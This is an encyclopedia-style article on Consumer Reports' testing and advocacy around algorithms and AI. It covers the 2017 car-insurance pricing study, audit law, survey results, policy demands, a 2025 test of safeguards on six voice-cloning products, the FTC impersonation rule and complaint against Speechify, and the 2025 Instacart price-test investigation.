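# Consumer Reports: testing and policy advocacy on AI products

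## What Consumer Reports is and what it asks for on AI

Consumer Reports (CR) is an American nonprofit, founded in 1936, that tests consumer products, publishes ratings and campaigns for consumer protection laws. Its anniversary issue, Consumer Reports (2026), covers 1,044 products, including cars, televisions, fridges and phones. CR has also tested algorithms and AI products since the late 2010s, and it lobbies Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures for rules on them.

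CR's standing as a judge of products depends a good deal on where its money comes from. It carries no advertising, and in comments to a federal agency, Consumer Reports (2023) described itself as a membership organisation "unconstrained by advertising". A manufacturer therefore can't respond to a poor rating by withdrawing its advertising. CR sells memberships and asks for donations, and it counts about six million members. It also has commercial partners. The same anniversary issue has a page for a car-buying service that TrueCar, an online car marketplace, runs for CR's customers, and CR rates the cars that the service helps to sell.

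Consumer Reports runs its own tests and can lobby with the results. It did this with the insurance regulator of Washington, D.C., in slides that drew on a 2015 investigation of car insurance. A good driver with poor credit paid a surcharge of $1,534, about twice the $792 surcharge for a drunk-driving conviction. Lobbying matters even more with software that judges people, because they can't avoid it the way a reader can avoid a bad dishwasher. A job applicant does not choose the program that sorts the applications and often does not know that there is one.

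Justin Brookman, CR's director of technology policy, leads this work. In *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that CR had worked on AI policy for the previous seven years and on data privacy before that. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst, covered algorithmic bias in the early 2020s. Grace Gedye, the policy analyst for AI, has been the usual author or contact for CR's positions since 2024.

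Most of Consumer Reports' (CR's) writing on AI is about automated decision systems, software that makes or shapes decisions about people by scoring, ranking or recommending them. CR cares most about consequential decisions, meaning decisions about access to something important, such as a job, a home, a loan, insurance, a school place or medical care. Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified worse treatment of a protected group that results from the use of such a system. Sampath (2021), in *Racial Discrimination in Algorithms and Potential Policy Solutions*, defines it slightly differently, as a system repeatedly producing unfair or inaccurate outcomes for one group. Neither definition requires intent, so a company's stated policy is poor evidence of whether its system discriminates, and someone has to examine the outputs.

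### The 2017 study of car insurance prices

CR and ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, jointly published CR's first large test of algorithmic fairness in April 2017. Consumer advocates had complained for decades that safe drivers in minority neighbourhoods pay more for car insurance, and insurers answered that those neighbourhoods are riskier. ProPublica and CR tested whether risk explains the higher prices.

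They needed prices and they needed a measure of risk. The prices came from a commercial data provider, Quadrant Information Services: 30 million quotes by zip code, for 44 profiles of driver. Risk was harder. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, the reporters sent records requests to the insurance commissioners of all fifty states and Washington, D.C., and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied claims data by zip code. From these they calculated, for each zip code:

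average loss = dollars paid out for liability claims ÷ number of insured cars

To hold the driver constant, the reporters based their main analysis on one invented customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. For each insurer, they fitted two flexible curves of premium against average loss, one for minority zip codes and one for the rest. ("Minority" meant more than 66 percent non-white residents in California and Texas, and more than 50 percent in Illinois and Missouri.) They then took the riskier zip codes and divided the average premium on the minority curve by the average on the other curve. A ratio of 1.30 means that the same teacher pays 30 percent more in a minority area than in a whiter area with similar claims.

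The ratio was above 1.10 for 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois, 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. In Illinois the gap appeared at every level of risk, but in the other three states it appeared only in the riskiest zip codes. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* gives the example of two Chicago neighbourhoods. Insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in East Garfield Park, which is mostly minority, and $216 in Lake View, which is richer and largely white. But Geico's price for a safe 30-year-old woman was $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

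The industry's main reply came from James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group. *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Lynch, 2017) called the comparison a beginner's mistake because it sets the losses of all drivers in a zip code against the premium of a single driver. In his example, heavy drivers cost $200 a year to insure, light drivers cost $100, and everyone in the minority zip code drives little. An insurer that charges a heavy driver $200 in both places treats the two drivers alike, yet the premium is twice the average loss in the minority zip code and equal to it in the other.

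ProPublica and CR replied within days in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (2017). They wrote that they had compared premiums in minority zip codes with premiums in whiter zip codes that had similar accident costs, and had not compared premiums with losses in that way. They said they had also repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles, with consistent results.

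The correction is fair, since Lynch's two zip codes have different average losses and the study would never have paired them. But his point still holds if the example is changed slightly. A white zip code where everyone drives a lot on safe roads could also have an average loss of $100. The two areas would then match on average loss, but a heavy driver would still cost twice as much to insure in the minority one. Repeating the analysis for other profiles doesn't solve this, because the profiles differ in age, sex, number of drivers and number of cars, not in how much the neighbours drive. Neither side provided data on whether people in minority zip codes do drive less, and by enough to explain gaps of 30 percent.

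Some of the other objections are weaker. Lynch complained that the study mostly ignored differences in policy limits, which is true for three states. But California's figures count only payouts at minimum coverage, and eight insurers there still showed gaps above 10 percent. California's insurance department objected that one insurer's losses can differ from the industry average. The reporters had found one filing in which an insurer, Nationwide, disclosed its own losses, and using those numbers increased the gap at its subsidiary Allied from 14 to 21 percent. Lynch also stressed that insurers do not collect data on race. ProPublica and CR never said they did. Their article pointed to credit scores and occupation, which insurers may use in some states and which raise prices for minorities.

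ProPublica also acknowledged that many of the curves fit the data badly. For one Allstate company in Illinois, risk explained only about 13 percent of the variation in premiums across minority zip codes. The poor fit makes the averages imprecise, and ProPublica suggested that it may also mean premiums have little to do with local risk.

The study is good evidence of a price gap that public risk data cannot explain, but weaker evidence that the gap is unjustified. Insurers could largely settle whether it is justified by releasing their losses by zip code. ProPublica and CR gave the industry their data and code and asked for the same in return.

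### Legal barriers to outside audits

Five years later, *Opening Black Boxes* (Consumer Reports, 2022) argued for "public interest audits" of algorithms, which are investigations by academics, journalists, advocacy groups or ordinary citizens meant to tell the public about possible harms. CR would prefer mandatory independent audits that follow government standards. Until those exist, it sees outsiders as the best available check, because a company that hires its own auditor can choose what the auditor sees. For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, commissioned an audit of one narrow hiring test and then announced a success, although nobody had audited its assessment of candidates as a whole.

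CR sorted audits into four types, each with its own practical and legal trouble:

- In a code audit the auditor reads the source code. Few companies allow it, and code without the training data often reveals little.
- In a crowdsourced audit volunteers share what a service shows them. Volunteers select themselves, causes are hard to isolate, and the terms of service may forbid the sharing.
- In a scraping audit a program collects results automatically. Website owners can block it or sue.
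- In a sock puppet audit the researcher creates fake accounts that differ in one trait. This is the best design for finding causes, but it usually breaks the terms of service, and a company that spots the fakes can delete them or feed them flattering results.

The insurance study comes closest to the last type because it used an invented teacher and changed the teacher's address to each zip code in turn. It would have needed fake accounts if a data provider had not sold insurance prices.

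This kind of research carries risks under several laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, might treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. Copyright law can apply to copying training data, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks. A company can also sue for breach of contract. By 2022 courts had narrowed the risk under the anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a person with legitimate access to a database does not break that law by using it for an unauthorised purpose. CR worried that each ruling covers only its own facts, and that a small research group cannot afford a court case to find out what is legal. Companies can also obstruct research without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements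 with the consent of volunteers.

CR asked for exemptions from hacking and copyright laws for good-faith research, a ban on contract terms that unfairly limit testing for bias, and access to the code and data of the most sensitive systems. It also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to treat deceiving a tester as deceiving the public. The model case was Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. The FTC won billions for buyers in that case, but on the ground that Volkswagen had misled buyers rather than testers.

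Section 5 of the FTC Act bans both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Deception is often easier to prove because a regulator need not weigh injury against benefit. Many consumer protection agencies also have no power over unfair practices. CR therefore wanted regulators to be able to bring deception claims against companies that cheat an audit.

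### What the public told CR

In May 2024 CR had NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, survey a nationally representative sample of 2,022 American adults. CR published the results in July. Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms* gives these shares of people who would be "very uncomfortable":

| Use of AI or algorithms | Very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
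| Playing a role in a job interview | 45% |
| Deciding whether a bank grants a loan | 39% |
| Screening possible tenants | 39% |
| Helping a hospital with diagnosis and treatment | about a third |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that the figure for job interviews rises to 72 percent when it includes those who were "somewhat" uncomfortable. In the hospital case, 72 percent of women and 56 percent of men were uncomfortable. The survey also asked about personalised pricing, which 47 percent strongly opposed and 7 percent supported.

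Two more survey questions bear on CR's demands. If a program had decided whether they got a job interview, 83 percent would want to know what information about them it had used, and 91 percent would want a way to correct errors. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* adds that the 83 percent figure did not fall below 75 percent in any demographic or political group. The 91 percent figure is weak evidence, because it is hard to imagine why anyone would decline to correct a mistake that had kept them from getting an interview. The questions also don't mention possible downsides, such as slower decisions or more expensive loans. The discomfort figures are more informative, because people could easily have been indifferent or unsure. On a milder question about companies using AI to choose which products to offer, "unsure"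 was the most common answer.

Consumer Reports found similar views in a later survey on banking and finance. In its *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), 74 percent of respondents strongly agreed that financial companies should tell them when AI is involved, and 57 percent thought current law does not protect them adequately.

### What CR asks lawmakers for

CR published its AI policy recommendations in March 2024 (*CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*) and restated those on automated decisions in August 2025 (*Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*). Gedye gave most of the reasoning for them in 2024 testimony to New York legislators (Consumer Reports, *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence*).

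CR's first demand is that companies disclose when an algorithmic tool helps make a consequential decision, because people cannot contest a judgment they do not know about. Such decisions include promotions at work and increases in insurance rates or utility bills. By 2025, CR wanted companies to inform people both before and after the decision.

CR also wants rejected applicants to get reasons clear enough to show whether the decision relied on a wrong fact, along with steps that could improve the outcome next time. If a tool is too complex for its user to give such reasons, CR says that nobody should use it for consequential decisions. This is probably the most far-reaching item on the list, since it would bar opaque models from hiring, lending and housing decisions, however accurate they are. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal,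 and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance, stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from doing so. Gedye conceded, however, that the notices lenders send under that law are often inadequate.

Correction deals with bad data. Would-be tenants have sued the screening companies RentGrow and CoreLogic after software confused them with people who had criminal records and similar names. Federal law already lets people correct their credit reports, and CR wants that right to cover the many other kinds of data these systems use. Appeal covers cases where the data are right but the judgment is bad. Gedye's testimony mentions video interviews that might mark down an applicant for a stutter. That applicant has no record to correct and needs someone to reconsider the result. CR's 2025 paper does not specify who that should be. Neither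 correction nor appeal was among the key proposals CR listed in March 2024, but by that July it was calling for both.

The case for testing is that companies may sell a decision system without checking that it works, and CR has collected examples. One résumé screener's two top predictors of job performance were having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared. An interview tool gave a tester who answered in German 6 out of 9 for English. Hospitals used an algorithm to find the patients who would become sickest, but it predicted spending instead. Because the health system spends less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how sick they would become. Researchers found that a widely used sepsis predictor did only slightly better than a coin flip.

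In 2024 CR wanted developers, the companies that build such systems, to submit to independent testing for bias and accuracy before release and regularly afterwards. It also wanted auditors to be regulated and developers to carry out their own impact assessments, which are documented checks for risks such as bias. In the 2025 paper, CR asks only that "companies" test their products and no longer uses the word "independent". The omission may only reflect the paper's short length, but it is still a real difference because CR had argued firmly in 2022 that audits on a company's own terms prove little.

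The two documents differ most plainly on enforcement. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a law instead of waiting for a public authority to act. CR called for one in 2024 because, in its view, federal agencies and state attorneys general have nowhere near the capacity to police biased algorithms. It separately asked for more money for the FTC and state regulators. The 2025 paper asks for either a private right of action or well-funded enforcement by state offices, so legislators who dislike private lawsuits can still support the rest of its proposals.

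CR says that existing rules, including Section 5, the credit laws and civil rights laws, already cover many of the harms from AI. It argues that secrecy makes those rules hard to enforce, and much of its programme would produce evidence for legal claims that people could in principle bring today. Some proposals go further, such as a duty to look for less discriminatory algorithms, a ban with limited exceptions on remote biometric identification in public places, and limits on how much personal data companies may collect.

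### CR's own AI

CR also uses AI itself and, on a small scale, offers it to members. Brookman told the Senate that CR uses AI to collect and review privacy policies, and that in 2024 it introduced AskCR, a generative AI assistant that answers members' questions from CR's own data. In September 2024, CR still described AskCR as experimental.

This creates a conflict of interest when CR reviews other chatbots. In CR's *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, reporter Keith Barry asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most reliable three-row SUV, then asked each to compare its suggestions with an alternative. All three usually included the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, a sound choice, but they also mixed up model years. ChatGPT recommended a 2026 Cadillac that is not on sale in the United States and a Lexus hybrid that does not exist. Gemini gave CR's reliability score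 for the Lexus GX as a perfect 100, when it was 46. Results improved when Barry told the tools to use only primary sources.

The mistakes are easy to check, and Barry showed where they came from. The exercise is much weaker as a comparison with AskCR. Barry asked one deliberately vague question, used only free versions of the tools, and did not count errors. His standard for reliability was largely CR's own ratings, which AskCR also draws on, and he reported none of AskCR's answers. One of the experts he quoted on the limits of language models manages AskCR as a product. The article discloses all of this and includes a caption acknowledging that AskCR can make mistakes too. Still, CR sells memberships that include AskCR, so it gains if readers conclude that the free tools are unreliable about cars.

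The conflict is milder in CR's lobbying. Most of the rules CR wants would not apply to AskCR, because a shopping assistant makes no consequential decisions about anyone. The rules that would apply, such as a duty to back up marketing claims and a ban on selling personal data that generative AI tools collect, would bind both CR and its larger rivals.

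## The 2025 study of voice-cloning products

CR has no comparable conflict of interest over voice cloning, because it sells nothing that competes with the products it examined in March 2025. A voice clone is an artificial copy of a person's voice that AI makes from a recording, which can be only a few seconds long. Clones can speed up audio editing and film dubbing, and they can give a voice to people who have lost the ability to speak. They can also help swindlers with schemes such as the "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative who has crashed a car or landed in jail and needs money at once. The scam is older than AI, but callers used to have to imitate the relative's voice themselves.

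In February 2024 CR asked people around the country about such calls. One member in Massachusetts, with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, fell for a caller who sounded like a nephew. Another, in New York, refused to believe the bank teller who recognised the scam. These stories show how persuasive the calls are, but not that the callers used AI, since a frightened listener may also believe a passable human imitation. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the FTC has no specific data on voice-cloning scams. It does count imposter scams of every kind. People reported losing $3.5 billion to those in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026), but nobody knows how much of that involved a cloned voice.

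### The test and its results

CR chose products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It wanted products that were free or cheap and that differed in their safeguards against misuse. With each one, researchers tried to clone a CR employee's voice from publicly available audio, as any stranger could. The table combines the results that Brookman gave the Senate with the prices that NBC Miami reported.

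| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Details needed for an account | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer's declaration only | More than name and email | $5 |
| Lovo | Customer's declaration only | Name, email or both | Free |
| PlayHT | Customer's declaration only | Name, email or both | Free |
| Speechify | Customer's declaration only | Name, email or both | Free |
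| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email or both | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | More than name and email | $1 |

Four of the products only required users to confirm, by ticking a box or doing something similar, that they had the legal right to clone the voice. CR easily made its clone with all four.

Of the products studied, only Resemble AI took steps both to check consent and to make customers traceable. Descript had the most demanding consent check but asked customers for almost no information about themselves. ElevenLabs charged a fee, which makes customers easier to trace, but accepted their word that they had consent.

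News reports of the test disagree about how many of the six companies had real safeguards. eWeek credited Descript and Resemble AI, while NBC credited only Descript and described the other five as easy to bypass. CR's figure of four out of six counts only the companies that had no technical check on consent. NBC's five also include Resemble AI, because CR got past its check without much trouble. Descript's check was harder to defeat, although CR did not consider it secure either, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). NBC's count is more useful to someone worried about scams, while CR's is more useful to a regulator who wants to know which companies had made any attempt to check consent. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards", which is hard to reconcile with CR's result.

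ElevenLabs also defended itself. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* lists the measures the company described to CR: customer screening, a voice-based test of users, a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and signed metadata to show where a file came from. CR was still able to clone the voice of its own employee, who was not a public figure.

CR also read the companies' privacy policies and sent the companies questions, which some did not answer. Some companies reserved the right in their policies to train AI on customers' voice data or share it with others. Some described practices that were more protective than their policies, but CR could not verify those descriptions.

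Testing one employee's voice was enough to show that in early 2025 a stranger could clone someone's voice on several commercial services for $5 or less. The study also shows that a consent check was affordable, since Descript included one in a free product. This matters for CR's legal case because other companies can hardly call the safeguard too expensive. The four-of-six result is not an estimate for the whole market, because CR picked the companies for their differences. (Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* calls them a representative sample, which contradicts CR's own account.) The test also can't show how often a clone would fool a relative or how many customers misuse these products.

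### What CR asked the companies to do

CR mainly asked for a technical check on consent, such as a recording in which the speaker reads a unique script. Existing audio of a person won't contain the script, so the cloner should need that person's cooperation. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a proposal from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, uses a language model to write a new consent sentence for every session so that nobody can reuse an earlier recording. The results for Descript and Resemble AI suggest that such checks make unauthorised cloning harder but not impossible.

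Requiring a script also excludes some people with excellent reasons to clone their voices. Someone who has lost the ability to speak cannot read a sentence aloud, and may have only old recordings to work from. CR also asked companies to consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of selling a do-it-yourself tool, limiting who can use the finished voice, and settling by contract who is liable for misuse. Staff could then make exceptions where a script would not work. Supervision would cost more, however, and would probably end the free services.

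CR also wanted companies to collect credit card details along with names and email addresses, so that investigators could trace fraudulent audio to a customer. This should deter a vindictive colleague more than a criminal group overseas.

Watermarks and detection tools are meant to help after a voice has been cloned. A watermark is a hidden signal that marks audio as AI-generated, and CR wanted each company to offer a tool that recognises audio from its own products. This is easier than general detection, which NBC described as often unreliable. But someone who receives a scam call has no file to upload, and the metadata that ElevenLabs promised would not reach them either, because it is attached to the file and a phone call carries only sound. The people likely to benefit are investigators, journalists and anyone whose reputation a fake recording has damaged. In one Maryland case that Brookman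 described, a school's athletic director reportedly cloned the principal's voice to make racist and antisemitic remarks.

Brookman conceded to the Senate that bad actors will try to strip out watermarks. Some advocates, including the EFF, oppose mandatory labelling partly for this reason. Brookman still supported it because some people will obey a labelling law and the techniques may improve. California passed a law in 2024 that requires generative AI products to embed hidden identifiers and offer detection tools.

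The remaining safeguards restrict whose voice a customer can clone and what the clone can say. Blocking clones of public figures addresses cases such as the fake Joe Biden calls that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. A political consultant and a magician made the calls with ElevenLabs, and the consultant was fined $6 million. This block doesn't protect private individuals, so CR also wanted filters that stop a clone from speaking sexual content or phrases common in scams. A filter can work even when a consent check has failed, but it will sometimes stop legitimate work, such as narrating a crime novel that contains a ransom demand.

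These measures apply only to companies that cooperate or that regulators can reach. A scammer could run an open-source cloning tool, and whoever runs the code can remove its safeguards. Brookman acknowledged that open-source and malicious services would escape labelling rules, and the same is true of consent checks. He also told the Senate that most of the scammers he had described used commercial tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own. If he is right, better safeguards would at least put off people with little skill or patience. It is unclear how many of the others would switch to tools without safeguards.

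### Liability for other people's scams

CR argues that existing law may already require these companies to do more. In testimony in May 2025, Brookman relied on the unfairness test in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which weighs injuries that consumers cannot avoid against benefits. The difficulty with this argument is that the company only supplies the voice, while the scammer tells the lie and takes the money.

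Brookman answered by citing cases in which the FTC held companies responsible for failing to prevent misuse by others. Nearly a hundred of them, going back to 2005, concern data security. A company that protects personal data poorly can commit an unfair practice even if someone else steals the data.

His closest precedent is Qchex, a company that let customers create cheques on any bank account number. It took no reasonable steps to check that customers controlled the accounts, and fraudsters used it to take other people's money. The FTC sued, and in 2009 a court ordered the operation to stop and its operators to surrender their gains. A voice-cloning service that accepts a ticked box looks much the same. In both cases, the victims never signed up for the service and have no say in how it checks its customers.

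The analogy is weaker on injury. A forged cheque draws directly on the victim's account, whereas a cloned voice causes a financial loss only if a listener believes it and pays. The FTC would want to connect such losses to a particular product, but that is difficult without watermarks or traceable accounts, so the lack of these safeguards also makes it harder to show that they are needed.

Brookman said that companies would not be liable for every scam. Because the test weighs benefits against harm, a company only has to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. A company whose product is open to serious misuse has to take more of them. He put the voice-cloning companies in this group, saying their products were likely to be used mainly for harm and had "limited positive use cases".

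That description is the weakest part of the argument. Earlier in the same testimony, Brookman said that voice cloning has "many legitimate uses", and he offered no figures on what customers do with it. But CR doesn't need the claim, because Section 5 applies to practices, and what matters is whether anyone benefits from the lack of a consent check. An audiobook narrator would spend perhaps a minute reading a script, and a company could handle the rare customer who can't read one separately. Even if nearly all cloning is harmless, a check that takes so little effort could still be worth requiring.

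A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is harder to judge by this test because it responds to so many kinds of requests. Anticipating every abuse would require far more resources, and restrictions could block valuable uses that nobody has thought of yet. Brookman also credited ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, with assessing risks such as unauthorised voice generation. But ChatGPT had readily produced ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant, and he thought developers should do more about such obvious abuses.

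The FTC might not achieve much by winning a case. Brookman told the Senate that the agency cannot collect penalties for most violations of Section 5, and that a 2021 Supreme Court decision often prevents it from recovering consumers' money. The agency also had only 1,221 staff for all its consumer protection and competition work, down from 1,746 in 1979.

CR had reservations about the NO FAKES Act, the main bill that could define companies' obligations. The bill, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would ban digital replicas of people without their permission and make platforms remove them on request. CR worried that the rich and powerful would use it to take down genuine recordings. The bill included no procedure for people to contest the removal of their speech, and the penalty for a dishonest request could be as low as $5,000. CR also wanted better protection for people who might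 be tricked or pressured into signing away their likeness. Most importantly for voice cloning, the bill would exempt toolmakers from responsibility in nearly all circumstances while overriding many state laws. CR said it could support the bill with amendments, but as written it might have left the six companies with fewer obligations than before.

### The unfinished FTC rule

The FTC could also write a rule, so that it wouldn't have to argue every case from general principles. In March 2024 it published one against impersonating governments and businesses. That rule doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson, so the FTC proposed to extend it to the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed to make companies liable if they supply goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, scammers will use for impersonation. The FTC gave AI platforms as an example.

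CR supported the whole proposal, but others objected to the part about suppliers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned in *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* that companies could not predict what the FTC would count as "reason to know". This is a real problem for voice cloning, because a service that asks its customers no questions could plead ignorance, but the FTC could treat its failure to ask as the offence.

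Six organisations requested a hearing, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading investor in generative AI, and the trade group TechNet. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with supplier liability "at this time", according to its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). It scheduled a hearing for January 2025 that would cover only the ban on impersonating individuals.

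So the provision most relevant to the six companies was dropped about three months before CR published its study. The rest of the rule would apply to the scammers, who are already breaking fraud laws. CR nevertheless started a petition that March asking the FTC to finish the rule, hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud, and keep enough staff to investigate them. More than 75,000 people had signed by the time CR delivered it later in 2025. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, CR asked the agency to "recommence" work on the rule and investigate voice-cloning companies under Section 5, and asked state attorneys general to use their own consumer protection laws.

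The FTC returned to impersonation in September 2026. McDermott (2026), in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation*, reported that the agency was considering new requirements for online platforms whose advertising systems help scams reach consumers. These requirements could affect fake celebrity endorsements, but not phone calls in a cloned voice. The existing rule still covered only impersonation of governments and businesses, and the FTC had not finished its ban on impersonating individuals.

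### The 2026 complaint against Speechify

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up the legal argument in a complaint about Speechify, which they filed with the FTC and state attorneys general. The complaint is a request for an investigation, not a lawsuit, and presents only the filers' side.

Speechify's voice cloning was free in March 2025, and the only check was a declaration. By July 2026, according to the complaint, Speechify sold cloning in paid plans starting at $19 a month and prompted users to read a script as well as tick a box. The changes since the test resemble two of CR's recommendations, but there is no evidence that CR's study prompted them.

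The federation found that Speechify's script prompt did not reliably establish that the speaker had agreed to be cloned, and that the company still asked for only an email address to open an account. The testers cloned a private individual and a public figure who had not licensed his voice. They then had Speechify's voices read familiar scam messages, including a fake tax demand and a grandchild's plea for bail money, and recreated the New Hampshire call in Biden's voice. Speechify evidently had no effective block on cloning public figures or on scam language.

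Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) makes the same unfairness argument as Brookman and also alleges that Speechify deceives people by presenting an ineffective safeguard as a real one. Deception may be easier to prove than unfairness, but people who receive scam calls never see the script prompt, so it can't mislead them. The claim applies better to customers or members of the public who trust the company because of its apparent precautions. It also gives companies a reason to offer no safeguard, since they would then make no false promise about one. Regulators would need the unfairness argument to act against those companies.

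The federation also anticipated a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. It argued that Speechify does more than host users' material, because its own software generates the cloned speech. This seems right about the audio, although the user still supplies the words and the original recording. The federation added that Section 230 lets states enforce laws consistent with it, and cited statutes on AI impersonation and digital forgery in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington.

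Speechify has legitimate benefits. Its founder, Cliff Weitzman, started it to help with his own dyslexia, and many people use such software because they find reading difficult. They can listen to a text in one of the company's thousand or so ready-made voices, so protecting that use doesn't require letting customers copy a stranger's voice without proof of consent.

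## The 2025 test of Instacart's prices

CR's test of Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, needed hundreds of people because a shopper who sees a dozen eggs at $4.79 can't tell that someone else sees them at $3.99.

### How the price tests worked

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or test prices. In 2022 Instacart paid $59 million for Eversight, whose software runs price tests, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Instacart began offering these tests to retailers in 2023. The software shows groups of customers different prices for the same product, so that the retailer can compare how much each group buys. A retailer might learn that a box of cereal sells far better at a lower price, or that charging 40 cents more for crackers barely reduces sales.

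Instacart told retailers on its website that Eversight could raise their sales by 1 to 3 percent and their profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent. It also said that shoppers would not know about the experiments and that the changes any one shopper saw would be "negligible".

A randomised test sets each shopper's price by chance. People often confuse it with two other practices. Dynamic pricing changes prices with supply and demand, as when a ride-hailing app charges more at rush hour. Surveillance pricing, or personalised pricing, sets a shopper's price using what a company knows about them, such as their income or past purchases. Instacart complained that CR and others had blurred these practices together. The distinction is fair, but Instacart had helped to blur it by advertising Eversight on its website as a way to "continuously drive growth with dynamic pricing".

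### What the shoppers saw

CR's partners were Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank and advocacy group, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit journalism organisation. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) also calls More Perfect Union a progressive advocacy group. CR recruited volunteers, mostly from its own members, and hosted four tests by video call in September 2025. More Perfect Union helped recruit volunteers and hosted a fifth test with Groundwork in a conference room in Washington, D.C.

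Two people from Groundwork and two from CR wrote the main report, Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025). One of the CR authors manages CR's campaign for fair pricing, and Groundwork's director used to advise Senator Elizabeth Warren. Their views could affect how the report presented the results, but could hardly affect the results themselves, since Instacart's platform produced the prices and the volunteers only took screenshots.

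In each test, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their carts at the same time, without buying anything. The tests covered three Safeway stores, two in Washington, D.C., and one in Seattle, and two Target stores, in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. Of the 437 people who took part, many sent incomplete screenshots or chose the wrong product or store, so the researchers analysed only 193 submissions. Losing more than half would bias the results if the prices people saw affected whether they sent usable screenshots, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

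Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 percent of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest. The gap reached 23 percent for several products, including corn flakes that cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69 at a Washington Safeway. Whole baskets differed less, partly because a quarter of the items did not vary. These are the lowest and highest basket totals that the report gives for each store:

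| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market. Two products are too few to measure the differences at those chains, but the check shows that the differences were not limited to Safeway and Target.

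The researchers also found that some discounts looked bigger to some shoppers than to others. Everyone in the Seattle test saw saltine crackers on sale for $3.99, but the crossed-out original price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. The report suggests this may conflict with the FTC's guidance against fictitious original prices. There may be no conflict if the groups had already been seeing different regular prices, because each original price could then be genuine.

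### The estimate of $1,200 a year

The best-known number from the investigation is an annual cost of about $1,200 for a family. The authors started from Instacart's own estimate of grocery spending, $363 per person per month, and applied it to a household of four:

$363 × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424 a year

They then multiplied this by the average difference between basket totals, which they put at about 7 percent:

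$17,424 × 0.07 ≈ $1,220

The five differences in the table average 6.3 percent, which would give about $1,100. This is only an approximate check because the report may not list every total, but the arithmetic is roughly right.

The $1,200 figure compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. In WNYC's *Instacart’s AI-aided Pricing Experiments*, CR's reporter Derek Kravitz accurately described it as a "cost swing" between the low and high baskets. The report uses the same phrase in its summary, but later says that a household exposed to average fluctuations would spend "roughly an extra $1,200". Fox Business' *Instacart’s AI pricing experiment drives up costs for some shoppers, study says* likewise said that families could pay $1,200 extra.

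At the North Canton Target, nearly 63 percent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest basket totals, which were 38 cents apart, and only 13 percent saw the highest. The average shopper there would have paid about 2 percent more than the lowest total, or around $350 more over a year of similar shopping.

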